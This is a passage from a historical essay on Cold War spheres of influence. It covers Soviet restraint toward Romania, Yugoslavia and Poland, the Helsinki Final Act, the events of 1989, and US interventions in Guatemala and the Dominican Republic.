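Zdeněk Mlynář, a secretary of the Czechoslovak party who helped write the Action Programme, took part in the Kremlin talks after the invasion. He wrote in a memoir that Brezhnev told the Czechoslovaks why no one would save them. According to *Prague Spring Reassessed*, a review that discusses the memoir, Brezhnev said that Soviet soldiers had reached the Elbe in the war and that the river was now the Soviet boundary, which Moscow would defend even at the risk of another war. He added that there was no such risk, because Johnson had assured him that the American government still recognised the results of Yalta and Potsdam, the Allied conferences of 1945.

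In Mlynář's fuller account, Brezhnev dated the reply to 18 August and said it covered Romania as well as Czechoslovakia. If he was telling the truth, the West's concession was explicit rather than tacit.

The American documents contain no such exchange, and several are hard to reconcile with one. In a closed meeting, Rusk, Clifford and Johnson all expressed surprise at the invasion. Johnson had planned to announce his trip to the Soviet Union the next morning, which would have been strange if he had just approved an invasion or guessed that one was coming. On 30 August, when reports suggested that Romania might be next, Johnson publicly warned against another invasion.

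In early September Rusk told the National Security Council that the United States had "never had any understanding" with Moscow about spheres of influence. He was answering Charles de Gaulle, the French president, who had blamed the Yalta agreements for the division of Europe. The State Department's *Summary Notes of the 590th Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that Rusk thought Moscow had violated the Yalta promise of free elections. If an American official had said that Washington still recognised Yalta, he would most likely have meant this promise, but a Soviet listener could have taken him to be accepting Europe's division.

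Rusk's denial has limits as evidence. He wanted "everyone" to know the American position, so he was partly giving his colleagues an answer to use in public. Washington also seems to have denied the story outside the Council, judging by the headline of RFE/RL's *U.S. Gave Moscow No Assurance on Czechoslovakia*, but a government that had made a secret bargain would have denied it too. Still, Rusk was speaking to officials who would have had to deal with the consequences of any such promise, and none of them is recorded as contradicting him.

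Brezhnev had an obvious reason to invent or exaggerate an assurance: he wanted the captive leaders to sign, and they were more likely to if they believed the West had abandoned them. He may have been exaggerating real American statements. Rusk had told Dobrynin in July that the United States did not wish to be involved, and Eugene Rostow had in effect repeated this on 19 August. Johnson had also said that Moscow could rely on the July position, although by then the invasion was under way.

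The Soviet armed forces apparently did not rely on American promises. Johnson told the Council that Moscow had taken measures during the invasion "to insure that they would not be blocked", which the note-taker took to mean a missile alert. Such an alert might only have been routine caution, but it fits better with Soviet leaders who expected American restraint than with leaders who had a firm guarantee of it.

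Most likely, then, Johnson made no bargain over Yalta, and Brezhnev presented American restraint as a bargain. Even without one, Brezhnev could truthfully tell the Czechoslovaks that nobody would fight for them.

### What the invasion cost Moscow

The UN Security Council voted 13 to 2 to discuss the invasion, with only the Soviet Union and Hungary against. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution condemning it. Rusk expected 80 to 90 votes against the Soviet Union in the General Assembly, where it had no veto, but the question never came to a vote there. On 27 August the Czechoslovak government, acting under the Moscow protocol, asked the UN to drop the matter.

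The Johnson administration cancelled several goodwill events, including a visit to the Soviet Union by a Minnesota band and a second inaugural flight to the United States by a Soviet airliner. Western European governments cancelled similar projects but, as Rusk told the National Security Council in September, did not break off trade. The administration worried that even its refugee policy might look like interference. Thompson advised it to welcome Czechoslovaks without encouraging them to come, because Moscow could present encouragement as intervention.

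The invasion did more lasting damage to Soviet interests in Western Europe. Before August, many American senators had wanted to cut troops there substantially, and some wanted to leave only 50,000. Two days after the invasion, Clifford told the Cabinet that the invasion might help prevent a cutback, and Wheeler soon advised that further reductions would be "less than prudent". NATO ordered a review of its military readiness. Its members had also been uneasy about 1969, when the treaty would first allow them to leave, and the invasion gave them a strong reason to stay.

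NATO officials acknowledged that the Soviet Union had "tightened its grip" on Eastern Europe, but they thought it could rely less on its allies' armies in a war and would have to keep more of its own troops on internal security. Major communist parties in Western Europe criticised the invasion, which made it harder for Moscow to present itself as the leader of a united movement.

NATO officials recommended limiting contacts with the political leaders of the five invading states to avoid appearing to condone the invasion. They saw little chance of an agreement on reducing forces in Europe, but still wanted to pursue arms control and better relations with the East, which they called the only political goal consistent with Western values. They proposed no penalty that would last until Soviet troops left.

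The strategic arms talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, about thirteen months after Johnson had hoped to begin them. The invasion caused only part of that delay. Johnson left office before they could begin, and Nixon, who succeeded him in January 1969, wanted to review American strategy first and to link the talks to Soviet help elsewhere. Nixon signed the first agreements with Brezhnev in Moscow in May 1972. Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia at the time, and the last left in 1991.

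Mastny rejects a well-known quip that the invasion was merely "an accident on the road to détente", arguing that it was a strategic turning point. The two views are partly compatible. The invasion could change how the two alliances prepared for war and still delay the superpowers' negotiations only briefly, because Washington wanted those negotiations for reasons that had little to do with Czechoslovakia.

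## Romania, Yugoslavia and Poland: where Moscow held back

On 30 August 1968, ten days after Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, President Johnson publicly warned Moscow against an invasion, which he had avoided doing all summer. Speaking to milk producers in San Antonio, he mentioned rumours of further Soviet action in Eastern Europe and urged that no one "unleash the dogs of war". The rumours were about Romania, which the Soviets did not invade. In December 1980 President Carter warned Moscow against invading Poland, and the Soviets did not invade there either.

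If these warnings worked, the West might have helped Czechoslovakia more by speaking up earlier. If Moscow held back for other reasons, then Soviet leaders sometimes chose not to invade even when no rival power would have used force to stop them.

### The Romanian invasion scare

Romania belonged to the Warsaw Pact, but Soviet troops had left the country in 1958 and its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, often defied Moscow. He had resisted Soviet plans to tighten the alliance. He also opposed the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Mastny reports that Ceaușescu told his colleagues the treaty would let the nuclear powers interfere in other states' domestic affairs. Romania still signed it in July 1968. Romania took no part in the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Ceaușescu publicly condemned it on 21 August.

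Within days of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Washington heard rumours that Romania might be invaded next. According to a telegram of 24 August in the files of the CIA (1968), Rusk asked Dobrynin about the rumours and reminded him how Americans would react to a second invasion. Rusk stressed that the Romanians had not started the rumours. Dobrynin replied that he had heard no such rumours and did not believe them.

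On Friday 30 August Dobrynin asked to see Rusk the next morning without giving a reason. According to the State Department notes of the National Security Council meeting in early September, officials thought he might be coming to announce a move into Romania, so they had him come that night instead. His message was about Czechoslovakia. Rusk told him that an invasion of Romania would have "incalculable consequences". Mastny dates this warning to 28 August, before Johnson's speech, but the American records date it to the evening of 30 August. Rusk also said that any move against Berlin would be of the gravest possible concern to the United States, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 13351* (1968).

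Dobrynin returned on Saturday evening to say that Moscow considered the reports about Romania unfounded. When asked, he said that this applied to Berlin too. Gulick reported in *Less Fear Over Rumania* on 2 September that American officials welcomed the reply but told the Associated Press it was not a flat commitment. The American embassy in Bucharest passed Dobrynin's remarks on to the Romanians. Davis records in *Telegram From the Embassy in Romania to the Department of State* that he told them Washington was not trying to evaluate the remarks.

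No American official is on record as proposing to defend Romania. General Wheeler told the Council that 19 Soviet divisions could move in at two or three days' notice and would quickly overwhelm any resistance. On 31 August, Walt Rostow sent Johnson a draft letter to Kosygin, which Rusk and Clifford had cleared. In the draft, which appears in *Telegram From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson, in Texas*, Rostow had Johnson ask Moscow to hold back and remind it that two world wars had begun in Eastern Europe. But he also had Johnson promise that the United States did not intend to do anything there that might threaten Soviet security, and the draft specified no penalty for an invasion. Johnson apparently never sent it.

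### Did Moscow plan to invade Romania?

Mastny found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever considered invading Romania. America's European allies were sceptical at the time, and British intelligence saw no suspicious movements near Romania's border with Bulgaria. The British government thought Moscow was waging a "war of nerves". The rumours continued, and on 19 November Dutch intelligence told the British that 150,000 Soviet, Polish and Hungarian troops would invade at four in the morning on 23 November, but no invasion took place.

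Ambassador Thompson told the Council that he thought an invasion of Romania unlikely because the communist system there was under no threat. Ceaușescu quarrelled with Moscow over foreign policy but kept tight control at home and allowed no free press or rival parties. By the standard Moscow set out a few weeks later in the Brezhnev Doctrine, he had not endangered socialism the way Dubček had.

Ceaușescu also moved quickly to repair relations with Moscow. On 24 August he secretly asked Tito whether Yugoslavia would take in Romanian troops if the Soviets invaded. Tito agreed, but said he would disarm them and put them in camps. China promised support without saying what kind. Ceaușescu then assured the Soviet ambassador of his loyalty to the alliance and promised not to raise Czechoslovakia with other communist parties. That autumn his representatives became unusually helpful in the talks on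 reforming the Warsaw Pact.

Johnson's speech therefore probably did not save Romania. Dobrynin's quick reply suggests that Moscow noticed the warning and wanted to calm Washington, but Soviet leaders lost nothing by denying a plan they did not have. Important Russian military records remain closed, so a plan cannot be ruled out entirely. But from what is known, Moscow had little motive to invade Romania while its troops were still struggling to control Czechoslovakia.

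The scare shows more about the American side. Rusk called the Czechoslovak crisis "a matter for the Czechs and the other nations of the Warsaw Pact" when he met Dobrynin on 22 July, according to the Soviet record quoted by Mastny. The American record has no such remark. If he did say it, he came close to telling Moscow that events inside the pact were not Washington's business. But by December, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Romania*, he was telling the Romanian ambassador that the United States could not accept that relations among states with the same system were purely Moscow's affair. He thought such a principle could lead to a "titanic struggle" among a few great powers, but he did not promise Romania help.

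### Yugoslavia and NATO's "grey zone"

Yugoslavia had a much stronger claim on Western support, although it too was a communist state without nuclear weapons. After its break with Stalin, it turned to the West for economic and military aid. Kanet (1990) writes in *Superpower Cooperation in Eastern Europe* that the Truman administration backed Tito because it preferred an independent communist state to one that Moscow dominated. Khrushchev's peace with Tito did not restore Soviet control. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964-1968 Volume XVII Eastern Europe*, Averell Harriman later told the Yugoslav ambassador that Yugoslavia had resumed normal relations with Moscow on Yugoslav terms.

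Geography also made American resistance more likely over Yugoslavia than over Romania. Yugoslavia bordered Italy and Greece, both NATO members, and had a long Adriatic coast. A Soviet conquest would have moved the line dividing Europe and brought Soviet forces to the Mediterranean. In Romania, Moscow would have been restoring discipline in an ally already behind that line.

When NATO ministers met in Brussels in November 1968, Rusk asked them to warn Moscow specifically against attacking or provoking countries in the "gray" zone between the alliances. The allies were not convinced that such a warning was necessary. Mastny lists the countries as Yugoslavia, Austria and Finland. Romania, a Warsaw Pact member, is not on the list, so even Rusk, the American who wanted the firmest warning, seems to have left it out.

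The ministers settled on vaguer language. In their communiqué (NATO, 1968), they said that any Soviet intervention affecting the situation in Europe or the Mediterranean "would create an international crisis with grave consequences". They named no country and did not say what the consequences would be. In the next paragraph, they said much more plainly that they would defend "the members of the Alliance against any armed attack". Time's *In the Wake of Illusion* reported that the ministers could not agree on what to do if Moscow invaded another country outside the alliance.

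The Yugoslavs were pleased to be in the grey zone but unsure what NATO would do if the Soviet Union attacked. According to a NATO report that the Bulgarian Foreign Ministry has put online, officials in Belgrade thought NATO's attitude would deter an attack for the time being. They seemed to expect political and material support rather than troops if one came. Hungarian officials questioned for the same report said that Moscow was unlikely to invade Romania, Albania or Yugoslavia, and that the NATO warning was ill-timed.

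Moscow formally protested only one of the alliance's new measures, an air surveillance unit in the Mediterranean, according to the U.S. State Department's *Research Memorandum No. RSE–1751*. Soviet ambassadors complained about the unit in five Western capitals and used the occasion to claim that the Soviet Union was a Mediterranean power.

Yugoslavia was also likely to fight back. Tito's partisans had tied down German divisions during the war, and after August 1968 his government began organising civilians for long guerrilla resistance. An attacker would have faced a hard war with the Yugoslavs and some chance of a wider one. Nobody can say how much each risk influenced Moscow, because it is not known to have prepared an attack.

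### Helsinki and the "Sonnenfeldt doctrine"

The division of Europe came closest to formal recognition in the Helsinki Final Act, which the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states signed on 1 August 1975. Brezhnev had sought such an agreement for years because he wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. The signatories declared one another's frontiers "inviolable", but allowed borders to change peacefully and by agreement. The Final Act did not grant Moscow dominance over the region, though Kanet writes that the agreements of this period also brought acceptance of the Soviet Union's "dominant position" there. It committed governments to respect human rights, and dissidents in Eastern Europe soon began to cite that commitment against their rulers. It also forbade intervention in another state's affairs "regardless of their mutual relations", which contradicted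 the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to send troops across those borders.

Four months later Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a close adviser to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, told a private meeting of American ambassadors in London that Soviet control of Eastern Europe rested too much on force, which was dangerous. He said the United States should encourage a more "organic" relationship between Moscow and its allies. When newspaper columnists obtained a summary in March 1976, critics accused the administration of wanting to make Soviet rule permanent and called the idea the "Sonnenfeldt doctrine". Sonnenfeldt replied that he had meant a relationship that depended less on Soviet power and left the Eastern Europeans more room. His remarks fit either reading. He took Soviet predominance as a fact, but he also wanted to loosen it, and he treated Yugoslavia's independence from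 Moscow as close to a vital American interest.

The reaction showed why the concession had to stay tacit. American presidents had lived with a Soviet sphere for thirty years, but seeming to approve of it could still do a president serious political harm. Ronald Reagan attacked President Gerald Ford over both Helsinki and Sonnenfeldt in the Republican primaries. In a televised debate with Jimmy Carter that October, Ford defended himself by saying that there was "no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe". He meant that the United States did not accept such domination, but the remark sounded absurd and Carter used it against him.

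### December 1980: invasion plans and Carter's warnings

Carter faced his own crisis in the region in August 1980, when striking workers at the Gdańsk shipyard in Poland won the right to form independent trade unions. Within months their union, Solidarity, had about ten million members in a country of 36 million. No communist government had ever faced an independent organisation of that size. As early as 28 August, a Politburo commission in Moscow had asked for authority to bring four divisions to full readiness in case Poland needed "military assistance".

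Some allies wanted Moscow to go further, as Gomułka had in 1968. In late November 1980 Erich Honecker, the East German leader, urged Brezhnev to call the Warsaw Pact leaders together and warned that delay would mean the end of socialist Poland. Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish staff officer spying for the CIA, then reported that Polish generals had seen plans for 18 divisions (15 Soviet, two Czechoslovak and one East German) to enter the country under cover of an exercise. The divisions were to be ready by 8 December.

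On 3 December Carter privately promised Brezhnev that the United States would not exploit events in Poland or threaten "legitimate Soviet security interests" there. American officials had discussed a similar assurance over Hungary in 1956. Carter also warned Brezhnev that relations would suffer badly if anyone used force to impose a solution on the Poles. He spoke publicly about the Soviet build-up, and on 7 December the White House announced that preparations for a possible invasion appeared to be complete. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the Johnson administration had been wrong to keep quiet in 1968. He wanted to deny Moscow surprise and give the Poles time to prepare.

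The Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on 5 December. Stanisław Kania, the Polish party leader, later recalled telling Brezhnev privately that an invasion would set off a national uprising. In Kania's account, Brezhnev answered that the troops would not go in for now, but might if matters got worse. The leaders left the Poles to restore order themselves. According to the University of Maryland's *Transcript of the CPSU Politburo Session, 11 December 1980* (1980), Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet party's chief ideologist, told the Politburo six days later that the meeting had been extremely timely.

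Carter's message arrived before this decision and could have influenced it, but the evidence that it did is thin. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow meant to invade or was preparing troops to support a Polish crackdown and, in the meantime, to frighten Solidarity. If the second view is right, the operation depended on Polish leaders who were willing to act, and Kania was not. The uprising he warned of was also a more alarming prospect for Brezhnev than worse relations with Washington, which had been poor since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a year earlier. Carter's message was probably one reason for waiting, but not the main one.

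### What the Politburo said on 10 December 1981

Soviet leaders spent the next year pressing the Poles to impose martial law. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the prime minister, replaced Kania as party leader in October 1981, but he hesitated too. The Bukovsky Archive's *Poland discussed in Soviet bloc (29 Oct 1981\*, Pb §2)* (2016) shows that the Politburo was worried on 29 October about his failure to act. At that meeting Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, already opposed sending troops. Ustinov said the Poles were not ready to receive them.

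The fullest evidence comes from the Wilson Center's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981), the working notes of a Soviet Politburo meeting on 10 December, three days before martial law. The Polish Politburo had by then voted unanimously for martial law, code-named Operation X, but nobody in Moscow knew whether Jaruzelski would go through with it. Andropov said that Jaruzelski was either hiding his plans from his colleagues or abandoning the idea.

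Even so, every member who discussed sending troops rejected it. Andropov, who had helped to arrange the 1956 invasion of Hungary as Soviet ambassador in Budapest, said, "We can't risk such a step." If Solidarity took control of Poland, he added, "that's the way it will be". Gromyko wanted the Soviet ambassador to tell Jaruzelski that no troops would come. Suslov said there could be no question of sending them.

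Andropov gave sanctions as a reason. He said that the capitalist countries had already agreed on economic and political measures that would be "very burdensome", and that Soviet leaders had to think of their own country first. Of all these cases, this is the clearest sign that the threat of Western punishment mattered to a Soviet leader. But the Politburo was willing to accept some punishment. Gromyko expected the West to refuse Poland credits and other help if the Polish government moved against Solidarity, and he saw that Moscow might have to make up some of the loss, but he still wanted the government to act.

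The Polish economy was a burden on Moscow with or without Western sanctions, and an occupation would have made Moscow responsible for it. Nikolai Baibakov, the chief Soviet planner, had just returned from Warsaw with a request for 350 kinds of goods worth about 1.4 billion roubles, including two million tons of grain. With the aid already under consideration, this would bring the total for 1982 to 4.4 billion roubles. Baibakov said the extra goods could come only from state reserves or from supplies meant for Soviet consumers. He also complained that the Poles were refusing to clean the dirty freight cars in which Soviet meat arrived.

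Suslov put more weight on the Poles. He told his colleagues that the Poles openly opposed the entry of Soviet troops and that sending troops would "mean a catastrophe". He did not say whether he meant a war with the Polish population, the collapse of the Polish party or damage to Soviet standing abroad. He had just spoken at length about the last of these, arguing that world opinion would not allow Moscow to abandon its policy of peace. But Poland was larger than Hungary and Czechoslovakia together, and its army was the second-largest in the Warsaw Pact. Fear that the Poles would fight had already helped to stop Khrushchev in 1956.

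Nobody at the meeting mentioned Afghanistan, so the notes offer no direct support for the view, found in many accounts, that the war there contributed to Soviet caution over Poland. The view is still plausible. Soviet troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for two years, the invasion had already brought an American grain embargo, and leaders who dealt with the war every week had no need to remind one another of it. But the other reasons they gave are enough to explain their decision.

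Moscow could avoid these consequences more easily because the Polish leadership might suppress the opposition itself. The Soviets did not have this option in Hungary by 31 October 1956, when communist rule had collapsed, or in Czechoslovakia, where the party leadership itself was carrying out the reforms. In Poland, General Jaruzelski had a loyal army and a finished plan for martial law, and he was asking mainly for supplies. Translator's notes from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media show that he repeatedly raised economic aid with Soviet officials between 8 and 12 December and had good reason to expect it as a reward for martial law. Still, the Politburo ruled out sending troops while it doubted that he would act, so it was not simply relying on him.

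No one said that NATO might fight over Poland, and Kanet writes that the Reagan administration never considered anything beyond political and economic sanctions. As with Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, the West had conceded Poland in the narrow sense that it would not go to war over it, but Moscow still held back.

### Would Moscow have kept its word if martial law had failed?

The Wilson Center retrospective on 1956 claims that Brezhnev and Andropov would "surely" have invaded if Jaruzelski had failed to suppress Solidarity. But Vladimir Bukovsky, a Soviet dissident who copied many Politburo papers after the Soviet collapse, argued on the website Soviet History Lessons that Moscow was not preparing to invade, that Jaruzelski knew this, and that Moscow refused his repeated requests for Soviet troops.

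Andropov's words are strong evidence for Bukovsky's view of Soviet intentions in late 1981, but they are less reliable as a forecast. It was easy to accept a Solidarity victory while there was still a good chance of preventing one, and in 1956 the Presidium had approved a withdrawal from Hungary and reversed itself overnight. Andropov also insisted on protecting the supply lines through Poland to the Soviet army in East Germany, and Ustinov said he was strengthening the Soviet garrisons in Poland. A Polish government that threatened those routes might have changed the Soviet leaders' minds. Still, "surely" is too strong for an intervention they had just rejected.

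Jaruzelski's own wishes are less clear. Konstantin Rusakov, a party secretary, told the Politburo that Jaruzelski hoped for foreign troops if his own could not cope, but Ustinov said at the same meeting that the Poles had asked Moscow not to send any. Jaruzelski may have wanted Soviet forces kept out at first but available if he failed. After the Cold War he defended martial law as a lesser evil that had spared Poland an invasion. The Politburo's discussion weakens that defence, although Poles outside the leadership had good reason to fear an invasion at the time.

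Early on 13 December 1981, Jaruzelski declared martial law. Polish soldiers and police cut the telephone lines, occupied factories and interned thousands of people, including Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa. Three days later, police shot and killed nine miners at the Wujek colliery. The operation succeeded within weeks without Soviet combat troops.

Reagan blamed Moscow as well as Warsaw. On 23 December he suspended government-backed credit for Poland, its fishing rights in American waters and its airline's flights to the United States. Six days later he stopped Soviet flights and restricted exports of high technology and of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. He did not restore the grain embargo, which he had lifted that April to please American farmers. In June 1982 he tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. His allies,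 who wanted the gas and the contracts, refused, and he gave up in November.

The sanctions hurt Poland, which was deep in debt to Western banks, more than they hurt the Soviet Union, and they did not bring Solidarity back. But the threat of sanctions may have mattered more than the sanctions themselves, because Soviet leaders could not know beforehand that the allies would quarrel over a pipeline and that American farmers would keep selling grain.

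### The end of intervention in 1989

By December 1981, the Politburo had privately decided against an invasion that the Brezhnev Doctrine would have justified. Mastny goes further and treats the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as the doctrine's last use in Eastern Europe, because it had shown how damaging intervention was to Moscow. But Moscow did not publicly renounce the doctrine. As long as Poles, Hungarians and Czechs believed that Soviet tanks might come, that belief helped keep their governments in power.

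Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gradually gave up that advantage. At the United Nations in December 1988 he said that every people had the right to choose its own system, and announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He wanted to cut military spending and win Western cooperation for his reforms at home, and an invasion would have ruined both aims. He also seems to have expected reformed communist parties to survive without Soviet force.

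Gorbachev's first test came in Poland. Jaruzelski's government legalised Solidarity in April 1989 and allowed partly free elections on 4 June, in which Solidarity won all but one of the seats it could contest. In July Gorbachev told the Council of Europe in Strasbourg that the use of force was unacceptable within alliances as well as between them. In August Poland got its first non-communist prime minister in more than forty years, and Moscow accepted him. The new government's promise to stay in the Warsaw Pact made this easier for Moscow to accept. In Hungary in 1956, Nagy's government had lasted only three days after announcing that it was leaving the Pact.

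In October 1989 a Soviet spokesman joked that Moscow had replaced the Brezhnev Doctrine with the "Sinatra doctrine", after the song "My Way". When the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks. On 4 December the five states that had invaded Czechoslovakia jointly condemned the invasion. The West had made no new threat to fight for Eastern Europe, and President George H. W. Bush took care not to gloat. The Soviet sphere ended because Moscow was no longer willing to use force to keep it.

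By Christmas, Washington and Moscow had reversed positions. Fighting had broken out in Romania between Ceaușescu's security forces and his opponents, and on 24 December the American secretary of state, James Baker, said Washington would not object if Moscow intervened to help the revolution. The American ambassador in Moscow raised the subject that day with Ivan Aboimov, a deputy foreign minister. Aboimov told him that the Soviet Union would not intervene, and that the Americans, who had invaded Panama four days earlier, could have the Brezhnev Doctrine as a gift.

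## The Americas from 1954 to 2026: when Washington was the intervening power

The Americans had been claiming special rights over their neighbours for more than a century and a half when Aboimov offered them the Brezhnev Doctrine. In 1823 President James Monroe warned the European powers against taking new colonies in the Americas. In 1904 Theodore Roosevelt claimed an "international police power" over badly governed Latin American states, and American troops occupied several of them over the next thirty years. Franklin Roosevelt renounced such interventions in the 1930s, but his successors resumed them during the Cold War.

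If the superpowers had the kind of understanding Keal described, Moscow should have stood aside in the Americas as Washington did in Eastern Europe. It usually did, but as Keal pointed out, it had few means to intervene, and Soviet leaders took the opening when Cuba gave them one.

### Guatemala in 1954

Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, legalised the communist party and redistributed uncultivated land, including land owned by the American United Fruit Company. The CIA organised his overthrow. In June 1954 a small force of exiles under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras, supported by CIA aircraft and radio propaganda. The Guatemalan army would not fight for Árbenz, and he resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas took power and undid Árbenz's reforms.

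The Eisenhower administration had prepared its justification that March at an inter-American conference in Caracas, where Dulles secured a resolution that treated the international communist movement as a form of foreign intervention in the Americas. *Revisiting the 1954 Coup in Guatemala* (Getchell, 2015) quotes the reasoning in National Security Council records that if communist subversion amounted to outside aggression, American efforts against it "could not rightfully be described as American intervention".

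This argument worked only if Guatemala's communists were acting for Moscow. In September 1953 the CIA and the State Department had instructions to gather evidence that Guatemala threatened its neighbours, and to fabricate it if necessary. Guatemala voted against the Caracas resolution, and Mexico and Argentina abstained. Dulles admitted to the Council that the other countries had shown little enthusiasm.

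Most historians think the administration exaggerated the danger. Piero Gleijeses, who used Guatemalan archives and interviewed people close to Árbenz, takes communist influence more seriously than most. He found that Árbenz came to consider himself a communist, but that Moscow did not control the Guatemalan party. The legal argument depended on foreign direction, so even the account that most supports American fears undercuts it.

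The Soviet Union did very little for Árbenz. His government bought one shipment of weapons from Czechoslovakia, old German arms captured during the Second World War. The shipment gave Washington a pretext and did not save him. Manuel Fortuny, the Guatemalan party leader, went to Prague on Árbenz's behalf and came away thinking that the Russians knew little about his country and had more pressing concerns. Moscow had diplomatic relations with only three Latin American states at the time. Getchell adds that Stalin's successors were still fighting over who would lead, wanted better relations with Washington and distrusted nationalists who were not communists.

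Moscow was more active at the United Nations. On 19 June, according to the US State Department, Guatemala appealed to both the Security Council and a peace committee of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body where Washington had the most influence. The next day the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, vetoed a proposal to leave the matter to the OAS. Lodge, who argued Hungary's case in the same chamber two years later, told him to "stay out of this hemisphere", according to Time's *Guatemala*. The Council agreed only on a French text calling for an end to the bloodshed.

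Guatemala and the Soviet Union got the Council to meet again on 25 June, but only four of its eleven members voted to discuss the question. Britain and France had been inclined to support a UN inquiry but abstained after strong American pressure. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*, Dulles complained that the French had pushed their text through although the matter was "of no direct interest to them and of vital concern to us". Lodge warned the two delegations that if they took an independent line in an area vital to the United States, Washington might do the same in Egypt or Tunisia.

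Lodge's warning came closer to an explicit bargain over spheres of influence than anything Washington and Moscow are known to have said to each other over Hungary, but he made it to allies. Soviet leaders received no such offer and did not act as if they had accepted one. The anger the coup caused across Latin America raised their hopes, and in January 1956 Bulganin offered countries there trade as a way to end their dependence on the United States. Getchell rejects the older view that the coup convinced Soviet leaders the region was out of reach. At that point Moscow was no more willing to concede Latin America for good than Washington was to concede Eastern Europe.

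### The Dominican Republic in 1965

On 24 April 1965 a revolt broke out in the Dominican Republic to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom the army had overthrown in 1963. Four days later President Johnson sent in the Marines, who had last been there in 1924. Another 22,000 American troops followed, according to Galati's *Military Intervention in Latin America*. Gleijeses writes in *Hope Denied* that they quickly occupied everything but downtown Santo Domingo.

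The administration first said it was protecting American citizens and serving humanitarian purposes. It soon added that it was preventing a communist takeover, and on 2 May Johnson said on television that the American nations "cannot, must not, and will not permit" another communist government in the hemisphere. The OAS charter forbade a state to intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". Nanda, a legal scholar who examined the American claims, recommended procedures that would leave the use of force in internal conflicts to regional and world organisations rather than individual states.

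Washington got regional backing only after its troops had landed. In May the OAS agreed to create an inter-American force. It had a Brazilian commander, but most of its soldiers were Americans already in the country. The last American troops left in September 1966, after the conservative Joaquín Balaguer had defeated Bosch in an election.

On 1 May 1965, the Soviet Union requested a Security Council meeting and proposed a resolution condemning the intervention in the Dominican Republic and demanding an American withdrawal (UN Security Council, 1965, record for 4 May). The Council did not adopt the resolution, and the Soviet Union sent no troops or arms. Paranzino (2025), in *The USSR, Cuba, and the UN in the 1965 Dominican Crisis*, finds that Soviet officials used the crisis to present their country as an upholder of international law, and that the crisis damaged the prestige of both the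 United States and the OAS.

The similarity to Western conduct over Hungary is real but easy to overstate. The Soviet Union had no troops or bases near Santo Domingo except in Cuba, and the rebels were fighting for Bosch, who was not a communist.

### Franck and Weisband on the Johnson and Brezhnev doctrines

Three years later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and its officials defended the invasion. In *Word Politics* (1971), the American scholars Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband compared what the superpowers had said about their interventions and found that Johnson's doctrine and Brezhnev's were essentially the same.

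American officials had argued over Guatemala, Cuba and the Dominican Republic that the states of the Americas formed a community with a common political system. They held that a foreign ideology could attack that community without a foreign soldier crossing a border. The other members could then use force against the state that had adopted it, they argued, and the dispute should go to the regional organisation rather than the UN. A Soviet lawyer could use the same argument to make the case for invading Czechoslovakia, replacing communism with counter-revolution and the American states with the socialist ones.

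Franck and Weisband thought that when a great power justifies its own intervention by appealing to a principle, it also shows its rivals what it will find hard to condemn. On this view, Johnson's words in 1965 made it easier for Moscow to act in 1968, whether or not anyone in the Politburo had them in mind.

The similar wording does not prove that Moscow borrowed it. Zhukov had already used much the same argument in 1956. Keal, in *Spheres of Influence and International Law*, notes that both superpowers justified their interventions mainly by their own security needs and only secondarily by law. Two governments with the same problem could easily have arrived at the same excuses. The Politburo would also have had its fears about Czechoslovakia if Johnson had never spoken. Franck and Weisband are more convincing about the aftermath of an invasion, when the United States had to explain why its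 own conduct had been different.

Washington usually allowed its neighbours more freedom than Moscow did. Mexico abstained at Caracas and later kept its embassy in Havana when the other members of the OAS broke with Castro, and it suffered no serious consequences for either. American troops left the Dominican Republic after seventeen months, while Soviet troops stayed in Czechoslovakia for almost 23 years. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, openly attacked the Dominican intervention and kept his post, whereas police arrested eight people within minutes when they protested in Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

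American officials also said they were keeping countries free to choose their governments, but this is a weaker answer because Árbenz and Bosch had both won elections. The American sphere was not always less violent than the Soviet one. Many historians trace Guatemala's later civil war to the 1954 coup, and a UN-backed commission estimated that the war killed about 200,000 people, many times the combined toll in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

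People lived very differently in the two spheres, but events followed a much more similar course when the dominant power decided to use force. Dominicans who wanted their elected president back could expect no more military help from Moscow than Hungarians had received from Washington.

### Cuba, where Moscow did contest the sphere

Fidel Castro came to power in January 1959 after his guerrillas beat the army of an American-backed dictator. He began buying Soviet arms the following year. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, hoping to repeat its success in Guatemala, but Castro's army and militia defeated them in three days. President Kennedy refused to send American troops to rescue the exiles. Khrushchev had publicly promised to help Cuba, but the fighting ended before he had to decide what help to give.

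Castro survived largely because, unlike Árbenz, he had armed his supporters. Getchell records that Alfredo Guerra Borges, a leader of the Guatemalan party, told Soviet diplomats in 1955 that the party's biggest mistake was failing to arm the peasants.

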